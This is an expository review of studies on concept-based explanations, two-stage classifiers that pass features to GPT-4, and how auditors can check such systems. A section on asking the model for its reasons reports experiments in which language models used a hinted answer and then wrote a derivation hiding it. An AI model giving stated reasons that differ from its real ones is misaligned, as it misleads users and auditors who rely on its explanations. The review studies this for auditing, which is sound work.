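The best result for visible features came on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the features judged 68 percent of these correctly, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047). People working unaided did about as well as those who saw the features, so the features seem to have protected people from a misleading answer without making them better at spotting fraud. Even this result is fragile, because the group with editable features saw the same information and did not significantly beat the answer-only group on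 these emails.

The sparrow results may show the opposite effect. On photographs that the model got right, people's accuracy was 74 percent without help, 85 percent with only the model's answer, 90 percent with visible features and 89 percent with editable ones. These figures and the overall scores imply that accuracy on photographs the model got wrong was roughly 70 percent without help, 55 percent with only the answer, 50 percent with visible features and 60 percent with editable ones. Seeing the features may have made people more willing to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right. But each person saw only two photographs that the model got wrong, and none of the differences between groups on those photographs was significant.

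### Who edited the features

People edited wrong features more often than right ones. With emails, they changed 22 percent of the wrong features and 9 percent of the right ones. With sparrows, they changed 33 percent and 5 percent. So they could find some of the model's mistakes, but they left at least two thirds of them uncorrected. About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows).

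Editing made no clear difference on emails, where people were right 82 percent of the time when they edited and 83 percent when they didn't. With sparrows, they were right 88 percent of the time when they edited and 79 percent when they didn't. When the researchers left out the 30 people who never edited, the group's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent, significantly above the answer-only group's 79 percent (p = 0.049). This is the only overall comparison in either experiment in which people with features beat people who saw just the answer.

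The comparison is subject to self-selection. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but removing the least active people from only one group undoes this. The people who edited may have been more careful or motivated, and might also have done better if shown only the answer. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out the non-editors made no comparable difference with emails. This only partly answers the objection, since extra care may help more with an unfamiliar bird than with a familiar kind of message. A better test would require a random half of the participants to check every feature.

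In the sparrow experiment, the researchers also excluded 209 of 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed had been in the unaided group. After the first 400 recruits, the researchers stopped assigning people at random and filled the groups that were short of people. The results were the same for the first 400 alone. If the unaided people who remained were unusually attentive, their score of 73 percent may be too high, and the model may have helped people more than the results suggest.

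### How the sparrow task favoured the features

The sparrow task had two species and six features, whereas the usual bird model has 200 species and 112 attributes. The researchers used only photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was visible, and checked the features by hand. They chose only attributes on which the two species differ. According to the species labels, any one of the six features therefore identifies the bird, so correcting a feature is nearly the same as naming the species. The linear layer classified all 59 test photographs correctly when given the true labels for all six features.

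The instructions gave the groups with features another advantage. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups with features received definitions of the six features, pictures of where to look and a note of which species each feature indicated. Some of their improvement may have come from this short lesson in bird identification, which a printed guide could provide without a model. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed a group that received the lesson and the model's answer but not the features the model detected.

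Some of the feature names shown on the screen also didn't match the labels used to train the detectors. A detector trained on "brown crown" (the colour of the top of the head) appeared as "crested head", which the instructions defined as having a small tuft. Another, trained on "buff nape" (the colour of the back of the neck), appeared as "warm-coloured eyebrow". These two detectors were also the least accurate, with F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Some of the errors that people corrected may have come from the new names.

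As in other concept bottleneck models, the linear layer received numbers, but the screen showed only "present" or "absent". Even with only six features, participants could not always reproduce the model's answer, and the instructions warned them of this.

Wrong features may also lead people to reject a right answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, Bogani and colleagues looked at photographs where the model named the right species but reported some wrong features. As the number of wrong features rose, people who could only view the features seemed more likely to reject the answer, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant by itself.

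### Blackjack players and the model's advice

An earlier pair of experiments is smaller and harder to interpret. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play 15 games of blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 points without going over. For each hand, a model processed a picture of the cards and output features such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, along with a suggested move.

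The researchers used two models, one that chose the best move in 98.9 percent of test hands and one that did so in 81.3 percent. They had eight groups of 13 people, four for each model. One group saw only the model's suggestion, the second also saw the features, the third could edit the features, and the fourth could edit them and see saliency maps. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

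Seeing the features raised the players' accuracy from 84.6 to 91.0 percent with the better model and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent with the worse one. The combined improvement was significant (p = 0.042) in a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08.

Players who edited the features were not significantly more accurate than those who could have edited them but didn't (p = 0.195). With the worse model and no saliency maps, editors scored 84.3 percent and non-editors 75.7 percent, but the two groups together had only 13 players.

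Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often players agreed with the model. Players agreed with it in 86.7 percent of the hands in which they edited features and 77.1 percent of the others. With the better model, this extra agreement did not improve accuracy, and the researchers warn that editing can lead to over-trust.

The researchers' measure counts agreement with any suggestion the model made, before or after an edit. Agreement with the first suggestion was almost the same in both sets of hands, at 76.7 and 77.1 percent, so the increase came from suggestions that players had produced by changing the features. A player who wants another card can keep editing until the model recommends one, then treat the recommendation as support. With the better model, edits tended to make the suggestions less accurate. The researchers classified most edits as attempts to explore the model rather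 than correct it.

Bogani and colleagues criticise the design on several grounds. They consider the groups too small and blackjack unlike the tasks for which people normally build these models. Players had to use sliders to edit features that are either true or false, so they could set "the dealer's card is worth 10" to 0.6, which has no obvious meaning. The study also had no separate group without help. Players made the right move 74.4 percent of the time in one game without the model, but this was always their first game, so later improvement may partly reflect practice.

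### Doctors looking at skin lesions

Furby and colleagues also tested 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease. Each judged whether each of ten photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model output up to 22 features and classified about 70 percent of the photographs correctly.

The seven doctors who edited features had an accuracy of 78.6 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for the other five. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis, so doctors often adjusted features that had too little influence to change it.

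The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 81.8 percent of the cases they did not edit and 65.6 percent of those they did. The researchers suggest that editing helped the doctors adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. But the doctors may have been more likely to edit when they already doubted the diagnosis. Bogani and colleagues point out that the experiment lacked comparison groups given no help, only the diagnosis, or features they could not edit, so it can't show which kind of help made a difference.

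In a larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that looks for features named by experts, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines. It then applies a rule that anyone can follow, diagnosing melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, and outlines where it found them. 116 clinicians tried to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles in three phases: without help, with the model's diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and the features.

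Clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they diagnosed correctly, rose significantly from 66.2 percent without help to 72.3 percent with the model's diagnosis. Adding the features brought it to 73.2 percent, but this further gain was not significant (p = 0.34). The features made clinicians 12 percent more confident in their own diagnoses and raised their trust in the model's diagnoses by 18 percent. Clinicians also agreed with more of the model's wrong diagnoses when they saw the features, 67.9 percent compared with 63.0 percent, though this difference was not significant.

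The same study shows why features on a skin lesion are hard to check. The researchers measured how much the features chosen for the same lesion overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The average was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the model. The researchers call this strong alignment, and the model does match clinicians about as well as they match one another. But if clinicians rarely choose the same features, they will often be unable to say which of the model's features are wrong.

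A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found that explanations did improve accuracy. It tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each, and their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 percent with the system's diagnosis alone to 82.7 percent with an explanation as well (p = 0.013). The new system showed only the feature it was most confident about. The researchers suggest that the earlier system may have confused people by showing every feature it detected.

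All the dermatologists saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and later with the explanation, so seeing them a second time may have helped. The researchers think this is unlikely, because radiology studies have found that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. There was no significant difference between the two phases on images the system got wrong.

The new system also produces the diagnosis and the features as separate outputs. Its explanation improved accuracy even though the diagnosis did not depend on it, while the earlier system, whose two-feature rule was open to inspection, brought no significant improvement. A true remark about a lesion can help a dermatologist whether or not it explains the model's diagnosis, so better decisions are poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

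### Confidence, trust and approval

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an assistant for kidney medicine and obstetrics with 16 clinicians. The clinicians became significantly more confident in their decisions, but their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve.

People may even approve of explanations they haven't received. After the blackjack games, Furby and colleagues asked players ten questions about the quality of the explanations and converted the answers to a score out of 1. With the better model, players who had seen the features gave an average of 0.78, and players who had seen only the suggested move gave 0.74. A questionnaire like this may mostly measure whether people liked the software.

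Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference in overall trust between the groups that had help. But people who had edited features were less inclined than the answer-only group to say the model could do the task better than a novice. With sparrows, their median rating was 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with the answer-only group's 5. The researchers describe this as a possible loss of trust, but a lower rating may be reasonable for a model that gets two in ten answers wrong.

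### Predicting the model's answer

An auditor may care more about knowing what the model will do than about making better diagnoses. Researchers test this knowledge by hiding the model's answer and asking people to predict it. If a strict two-stage model shows its features and its rule, people should be able to predict the answer by applying the rule to the features.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared a decision tree with a list of numerical weights in a study with 340 participants. People saw six attributes of a mushroom or a wine and predicted which of two classes a neural network would choose. The tree and the weights both approximated this network and agreed with it on 90 percent of the items, so a person who applied either one perfectly would score 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

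Neither form of explanation was always better. When people could see the explanation, they correctly predicted the network's answers about mushrooms 78.7 percent of the time with the tree and 65.6 percent with the weights. When they predicted its answers about wine from memory, the tree group scored 63.9 percent and the weights group 72.3 percent. The tree group did much better with the tree in view than from memory for both mushrooms and wine. A tree seems easy to follow but hard to remember, so people who use one are better off keeping it in view.

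People scored below 90 percent even with the tree in view, which had no more than three levels. The researchers had excluded 300 people who failed questions about how to read the display, so the general public would probably do worse.

People found it harder to change the answer. When the researchers asked them to alter one attribute of a wine to make the network switch classes, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time after learning the weights and 26.8 percent after learning the tree. An applicant whose passport photograph has been rejected faces the same kind of task. Some attempts failed because the tree's thresholds differed from the network's. In a real two-stage model the tree makes the decision, so its thresholds are exact and people might do better.

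Linear models can be hard to predict too. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit a text and see how the model's prediction and explanation changed. When they later predicted the model's answers for new texts, they did only slightly better than guessing, and those who had seen explanations did no better than the rest. This was true even for a linear model that considers only which words a text contains.

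Inaccurate explanations make a rule harder to learn. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how often the explanations were correct and asked participants to describe the model's rule, which depended on peaks or troughs in a graph. Fourteen people identified the rule when the explanations were always correct, 17 when they were correct 85 percent of the time, 4 at 70 percent and 2 at 55 percent. People can apparently tolerate a few errors, but a perception stage that is often wrong could keep users from understanding even a simple decision stage.

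Tests with people are slow, so *ConSim* (2025) replaces them with a language model that is given the explanations and predicts the explained model's answers. This can show whether an explanation contains enough information to predict those answers, but not whether a person would notice, remember and use it.

### How many features people can handle

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the number of features in an experiment with 125 people recruited online. The model was an end-to-end network that recognises scenes, such as bedrooms. The researchers explained its answers afterwards as weighted sums of objects in the picture.

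Participants looked at a photograph and ticked the objects they saw from a list of 8, 16 or 32. The computer then added up the weights and displayed a score for each of four scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the network would predict. A fourth group saw example photographs of each scene instead. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct objects would give the network's answer the highest score, so a person who ticked every object correctly would always have seen the right scene come first. These are the results:

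| Explanation | Objects recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 objects | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 objects | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 objects | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the groups with lists, each prediction in the table is the scene that scored highest. The computer did the arithmetic, so errors in these predictions came from people ticking the wrong objects. With longer lists, people took more time and missed more objects, but the predictions hardly changed. The example photographs worked almost as well as the lists and took less time.

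The researchers recommend using no more than 32 features. They based this limit mainly on what participants preferred after seeing the accuracy of explanations of different lengths. 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 features, and 6 percent chose 64. Recognition was already worse at 16 features than at 8, and performance did not suddenly fall at 32. Bogani and colleagues cite this study as a reason for using only six features.

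The total number of features may matter less than the number a person has to check to follow one decision. With a linear layer, a user may have to check every feature, because many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. With a decision tree, the user checks only the features on one path, so a tree larger than the leaf classifier's could use dozens of features and still require only a few checks per decision.

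## Leaf and room classifiers that hand the decision to a language model

Solko-Breslin and colleagues also built two classifiers, one for leaves and one for rooms, that make their decisions by sending a request to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A reader can follow the path through a decision tree, or at least see the list of weights in a linear layer, but these classifiers provide neither.

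The leaf classifier uses the same photographs and the same 11 species as the version with the decision tree, and its network again outputs a margin, a shape and a texture. A program then puts these three words into a prompt and sends it to gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4. The prompt describes the model as an expert in classifying plants by their leaves and ends with "Give your answer without explanation", so the user gets only a species name.

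In the paper's appendix, the blanks in this prompt appear to be swapped, so that the program supplies a plant's name and GPT-4 chooses among the margins, shapes and textures. The main text describes the opposite, so this is probably a mistake. If the appendix were right, the program would need only 11 answers from GPT-4, describing the typical leaf of each plant, and a person could read them as easily as the tree.

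The room classifier sorts photographs into nine room types, such as bedrooms, kitchens, labs and basements, with 830 photographs for training and 92 for testing. Its perception stage combines YOLOv8, an existing object detector that the researchers left unchanged, with a small network that they trained. Together these produce a list of up to ten objects, possibly with repeats. The program sends the list to GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, and asks which of the nine room types is most likely.

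### How accurate the two systems are

The leaf classifier identified 79.95 percent of the test leaves correctly, averaged over ten runs, and the room classifier identified 68.59 percent of the rooms. Both learned through ISED, the sampling method described earlier. Networks that predicted the answer directly from the photograph scored 3.82 points lower on leaves (about 76 percent) and 31.42 points lower on rooms (about 37 percent).

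The difference on leaves is about four leaves in 110, less than the standard deviation of 5.71 points between runs. The version with the decision tree scored 82.32 percent, so GPT-4 did not improve accuracy over a rule that anyone can read. It did save the designer from finding or writing that rule.

The difference on rooms is much larger, at 31 points, but the comparison is uneven. The two-stage system started with a detector that already recognised objects, while the direct network was a seven-layer model trained on only 830 photographs. CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to phrases, scored about 51 percent when given only the names of the rooms, so pretraining may explain part of the difference. All of these figures measure accuracy rather than whether a person can follow a decision.

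### What the user keeps and what she loses

Suppose the room classifier reports "bed, lamp, pillow, chair" and answers "bedroom". The user can compare the words with the photograph. She knows that GPT-4o received nothing else about the picture, so the colour of the carpet could have affected the answer only by changing the list. She can also delete "bed", send the prompt again and see whether the answer changes.

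The system therefore passes the test of sufficiency, provided that the user sees the list exactly as the program sends it. The order of the words may also matter. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, describes experiments in which models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. If the network's output determines the order of the objects, that order could carry information about the photograph that no user would think to look for. Sorting the list alphabetically before sending it would prevent this.

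With GPT-4, the user loses the rule. In the tree, anyone who sees "serrulate" knows that shape and texture made no difference. She can't tell which of the three words mattered to GPT-4's answer without experimenting, so she doesn't know which ones to check against the leaf. GPT-4 also uses knowledge that nobody wrote down for this task. It has presumably processed far more text about lemon trees than about pongam trees, and it might choose lemon whenever a description fits both. A botanist could object to that bias if it appeared in a rule.

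The decisions can also change when the provider withdraws a model. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company shut down gpt-4-1106-preview on March 26, 2026, although another table on the same page gives October 23. Either way, ordinary customers can no longer send a leaf description to the model that produced the 79.95 percent result. The room system used GPT-4o, but the paper doesn't specify which dated version. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two versions on January 14, 2027, and recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement. The leaf tree, which comes from a database published in 2015, still gives the same answers.

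### Reading 120 answers, or 29 billion

For the leaf classifier, most of these losses are avoidable. A leaf has 120 possible descriptions, so the program can send GPT-4 at most 120 different prompts. Someone could send them all and print the answers in a table a few pages long. As long as the model stays fixed and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the table would contain every decision the second stage can make.

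Solko-Breslin and colleagues set top-p, a parameter that controls how many of the likely next words the model may choose from, to 0.00000001, which leaves only the most probable word. The same prompt should then get the same answer each time. An auditor could easily test this by sending each prompt ten times, which takes 1,200 requests.

Researchers have already tabulated language models' answers for larger sets of inputs. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task used two to four features, and the researchers collected an answer for every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. They also reworded the income prompt 50 times for one model, and its predictions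 changed only in a narrow region where the answer switches from "no" to "yes". Predictions from leaf descriptions may be less stable, because margins and textures have no natural order and many descriptions could be borderline between two of the 11 species.

Training already produces most of the leaf table. ISED ran the decision stage on 100 sampled descriptions for each of 330 photographs, in 30 passes through the data. That makes 990,000 evaluations, but no more than 120 different prompts. *CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that builds such a table before training begins, by running the decision stage on all combinations of features, or a sample of them, and recording the answers. The paper applies this method to both GPT-4 tasks.

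Once the designer has the leaf table, they no longer need the language model. The table is a logic program with 120 facts, even though DebugML explains that systems like Scallop can't handle tasks that involve GPT-4 because nobody can express GPT-4 as a logic program. The table is much longer than the tree's fifteen rules and may have no obvious pattern, but a reader could sort it by species, find an error such as a row that maps lobed leaves to basil, and correct it.

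The room classifier is far too large for this. With n types of object, repeats allowed and order ignored, the number of lists with at most ten objects is

C(n + 10, 10) = (n + 10)! / (10! × n!)

For 45 types this gives 29,248,649,430 lists, including the empty one. If order matters, there are about 35 quadrillion. The paper is inconsistent about the number of types, giving 45 objects when it describes the task and 47 possible values when it discusses the results. With 47 types, there are about 43 billion unordered lists.

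Running all 29 billion prompts at 100 answers a second would take more than nine years, and nobody could read all the answers. Training used 100 samples for each of 830 photographs in each of up to 100 passes. That is at most 8.3 million evaluations, which would cover less than 0.03 percent of the possible lists even if none were repeated.

An auditor therefore has to rely on samples. If she draws 300 lists at random and finds no absurd answers, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all lists produce one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But 1 percent of 29 billion lists is still 290 million. Most random lists would also be strange combinations that no photograph produces. She would do better to sample the lists that the network outputs for real rooms, and to sample again whenever the photographs or the language model change.

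The designer could also shorten the lists, for example to at most three objects each. That would leave only 17,295 non-empty lists, so a program could send them all to GPT-4o. The classifier would probably lose some accuracy, but nobody has measured how much.

### What the network learns to report

Even a complete table shows only how GPT-4 gets from words to answers, not whether the words describe the picture. They may not, because the network, as with the tree, learns its features from the final labels and so can produce any words that make GPT-4 give the right answer.

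GPT-4's mistakes can make this worse. Suppose a lemon leaf looks entire, elliptical and glossy, but GPT-4 answers "guava" to that description and "lemon" to "serrulate, elliptical, glossy". Training then favours the inaccurate description over the accurate one. A designer can look for such conflicts in the rules of a decision tree. With GPT-4, the conflicts come from associations that nobody has listed, and the network learns to compensate for them without anyone noticing.

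The network also has many ways to do this, because each species has about 11 descriptions on average and only one has to work.

In the room classifier, the network might recognise kitchens by their tiles and output "oven" for every kitchen, whether or not an oven is visible. GPT-4o would then answer "kitchen" each time. The system could get a perfect score with nine such words, one for each type of room. The pretrained detector may make this less likely, since it already responds to real objects. But the researchers don't describe using object labels to train the network they added to it.

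No published study seems to have checked the features in either GPT-4 system. The ten people who judged leaf features for Stein and colleagues judged the output of a network trained with the tree. The same study also tested two other tasks whose true features are known. In the cases that only the trained system got right, it reported the true features 14 percent of the time for questions about computer-drawn scenes and never for questions about family relationships in a text. Those systems used ordinary programs, and the cases were not typical, so the figures don't apply directly to the room classifier.

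Accuracy on the final answers can't replace such a check. Choi and colleagues trained several systems to add 1,024 handwritten digits. Two of them got similarly few sums right, 2.73 and 1.21 percent, but one read 93.69 percent of the individual digits correctly and the other only 17.92 percent.

One person could check the room classifier's object names against its test photographs in a day or two. The 92 photographs yield at most 920 names, and it takes no expertise to see whether a room contains an object such as an oven.

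### Asking the model for its reasons

The leaf prompt forbids an explanation, so the simplest fix is to ask for one. GPT-4 might then answer "lemon, because citrus leaves often have fine teeth". The reader could dispute that reason, but the explanation is faithful only if GPT-4 chose lemon because of the teeth.

A language model's stated reasons are often not its real ones. *Opening the Black Box* describes experiments that included the correct answer in a question as a hint. The models often used the hint, then invented a derivation that didn't mention it. In other cases, models corrected a mistake in their reasoning without changing the written version. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before answering, reviews earlier evidence that faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning matches the real reasoning, varies with the model, the task and the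 structure of the reasoning. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will explain its decisions about leaves faithfully.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these experiments prove less than they seem to, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The explanation is then incomplete rather than false. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to rule out an unmentioned cause, such as a general preference for lemons.

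*Position* (2026) describes a direct test: changing whatever the model's explanation cites as decisive and checking whether the model then behaves as the explanation implies. If GPT-4's explanation attributes its answer to the fine teeth, someone can change "serrulate" to "entire" and run the model again. If the answer is still "lemon", the teeth were not necessary for it.

Mayne and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind. They asked each model to explain a prediction by giving a change to the input that would have reversed the prediction. They had already tabulated all the models' answers, so they could look up whether the change worked and whether a smaller one would have been enough.

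Without further instructions, the models usually gave changes that worked but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks. But when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46 percent of its answers were the largest house in the data, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. These answers are correct, but the user learns almost nothing from them about where the model's decision changes.

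When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9 percent of answers were the smallest possible change. Unstable predictions don't explain these failures. For the model whose prompt the researchers reworded, 91.4 percent of the failed changes on the income task still failed under all 50 wordings. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict their own decisions better, although the more capable models in the study had no clear advantage.

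A model's explanations can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the features that models rated as important with the features they would change to reverse an answer. The two agreed more closely for Claude 4.6 than for other models, which is a useful sign of consistency. An explanation can also match human reasoning without matching the model's. The remark about citrus leaves, for example, could be botanically correct but unrelated to how GPT-4 reached its answer. For this reason, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures separately whether a change reverses the model's answer and whether it involves evidence that people consider relevant.

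Stated reasons can still help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants who saw a model's explanations predicted its answers to altered questions more accurately and confidently. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

Asking GPT-4 to write its reasons before its answer may also change the answer. The network learned its features from the answers GPT-4 gave under the original prompt, so the builder would have to measure the accuracy again and perhaps retrain the network.

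### Changing the features and asking again

An explanation is only a prediction about how the model would behave, and a user can often observe the behaviour itself. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but "max" didn't set the highest number the function could return. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

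The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading the first model's internal activity did not improve these predictions. The tools often detected the cause and the effect but rarely connected them. One tool, which describes internal activity in plain words, stated the connection for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Training a model to predict the effects of edits on its own answers worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training it to write explanations had mixed results.

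Karvonen and colleagues add that predicting the effect of an edit isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model can just make the edit. This is easy for a leaf, since any description has only 12 neighbours that differ from it in one feature: five in margin, four in shape and three in texture. Twelve prompts are therefore enough to find every one-feature change that would alter the answer.

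A list of ten objects allows up to ten deletions and 440 replacements, but changing one object at a time can mislead the user. If the list contains both "bed" and "pillow", deleting either one may leave the answer at "bedroom", and she may conclude that neither matters unless she deletes both. A program could test every combination, since ten different objects have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sublists. It could send each sublist to GPT-4o and display the smallest ones that still produce "bedroom". The user would then know exactly how that answer depends on the listed objects, but little about how the system treats another room.

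These queries test whether the answer depends on the word "bed", but not whether the network reported that word because it detected a bed. If the network reported "bed" because of the wallpaper, deleting the word would change the answer in the same way.

### Fitting a tree to the model's answers

A user who wants a general rule can collect GPT-4's answers and fit a decision tree to them. Researchers call such a tree a surrogate, and they judge it by its fidelity:

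fidelity = inputs on which the tree and the model agree / inputs compared

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a sample from agreement on every possible input. For the leaf classifier, the sample can include all 120 possible inputs. A decision tree with enough branches would reproduce every answer, though it might be no easier to read than the table. An auditor could instead choose a short tree that matches 108 of the answers (90 percent fidelity) and list the 12 exceptions. Together, the tree and the list would still describe the decision stage exactly.

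For the room classifier, fidelity is always an estimate, and a high average can hide a branch where the tree often disagrees with GPT-4o. Suppose a tree first splits on whether the list contains a bed. Of 1,000 test lists, 900 have no bed, and the tree agrees with GPT-4o on 882 of them. The other 100 have a bed, and it agrees on 60. Its overall fidelity is 94.2 percent, but someone who photographs a room with a bed gets the wrong account of GPT-4o's decision 40 percent of the time. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool for querying decision trees and defines fidelity separately for each end point of a tree, which would expose the problem.

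In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) use a surrogate other than a tree. Their model explains a language model's classification of a text by comparing the text with typical sentences. They report that it outperforms existing explanation methods and needs relatively few examples. This approach suits long texts better than lists of three leaf features, for which a tree or a table is simpler.

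If the surrogate tree's fidelity is below 100 percent, the operator has to choose which model makes the decisions. If GPT-4o makes them, the tree sometimes describes them wrongly, and the user can't tell when from the tree alone. If the tree makes them, its rules faithfully explain every answer, but some answers will differ from GPT-4o's. Those answers won't necessarily be worse, since on leaves the hand-written tree was at least as accurate as GPT-4. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report no comparable tree for rooms.

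A tree can also share decisions with a language model. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a tree learns from a language model that chooses how a system should recover from faults. The tree starts with a few shallow rules. When the language model's answer contradicts a rule, the tree splits that rule at the first feature on which the two cases differ. The tree decides alone only when it uses a rule that the language model has confirmed in more than one episode, and the language model decides all other cases. A room classifier of this kind could show the user whether an answer came from a printed rule or from GPT-4o.

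### Having the model write the rule once

A designer could ask GPT-4 once for a program that maps margin, shape and texture to a species, rather than consulting GPT-4 about every leaf. The designer could read and correct the program before using it, and later changes to the model would not affect the program.

*Lie to Me* mentions an early version of this idea called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into code. The code is a faithful explanation by construction because it computes the answer. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) applies the idea to two-stage models. A language model turns an expert's written knowledge into a logical formula, which the system uses both in training and in making decisions.

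The program might classify some leaves differently than GPT-4 would have. This doesn't make its decisions harder to inspect, since GPT-4 no longer makes them, but the program still has to classify leaves well. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) reports that asking a language model for a complete decision tree often gives unstable results. Its method prompts the model for individual rules and uses statistics to arrange them into a tree. The paper warns that the rules may be wrong if the model has too little knowledge of the subject, and that they can inherit its biases. A botanist can at least check a printed rule for such errors.

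A language model can also write the functions that compute features from the raw input, as in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), where a learning algorithm then combines the features in a decision tree. The resulting models contain no neural network, but on chess positions, images and texts they were often nearly as accurate as neural networks. This could help with grounding in leaf classification, because a person can read a function that counts the teeth along a leaf's outline and check what it measures, which they can't do with a network's "serrulate" output.

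A builder who keeps the trained network can't simply replace GPT-4 with a program, because the network has learned to produce descriptions that GPT-4 answers correctly. Suppose it reports "entire, ovate, glossy" for many lemon leaves because GPT-4 answers "lemon" to that description. A new program that follows the published tree would classify all of those leaves as pongam. Moving to a newer language model carries the same risk, and OpenAI advises customers to compare the outputs of both models on representative requests before they switch. For the leaf classifier, the builder can compare all 120 answers and retrain the network if too many differ. The change would be easier if the network's descriptions were accurate, because their accuracy wouldn't depend on which program or language model made the decision.

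Writing the rule as code also makes a decision easier to inspect only if the code determines the decision. A generated program can call black-box models, as programs that answer questions about images often do. A reader can then follow the program's steps without knowing how those models produced their results.

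## Questions about images answered by code that calls pretrained models

The GPT-4 classifiers kept a trained perception stage and used a language model to make the decision. Other systems use an explicit program for the decision and get the features by prompting a large pretrained model, without training a network through the program. Either a person writes the program or a language model writes new code for each question.

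### Features from a prompted model

Stein and colleagues tested a method that prompts a model for features and passes them to a program fixed in advance. The CLEVR benchmark asks about the size, shape, colour and material of cubes, spheres and cylinders in computer-drawn scenes. The model lists the objects and their properties, and the program works out the answer from the list. The CLUTRR benchmark asks how two people in a short story about a family are related. Each feature is a relationship between two people, and the model picks it from 22 possibilities or reports it as "unknown".

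Suppose a story reads: "Anna took her brother Ben to lunch. Ben's daughter Clara came too." The model extracts two features, "Ben is Anna's brother" and "Clara is Ben's daughter." The program applies the rule that a brother's daughter is a niece and outputs that Clara is Anna's niece. A reader can check both features against the story much more easily than they could judge the texture of a leaf.

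These are the percentages of questions that some of the systems answered correctly:

| Perception stage | CLEVR | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with Scallop | 75.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters, prompted | 25.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters, prompted | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters, prompted | 90.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 76.5 | 76.0 |

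Training still won on handwritten arithmetic, where Scallop scored 96.6 percent and the best prompted model 71.0.

The researchers also compared Gemini plus a program with Gemini alone, which was prompted to write out its steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). They measured a question's complexity by the number of reasoning steps it needs in CLUTRR and by the length of the program it needs in CLEVR. As CLUTRR's family questions became more complex, accuracy stayed high with a program, while chain-of-thought prompting fell behind. The version with a program was also more accurate and steadier on CLEVR.

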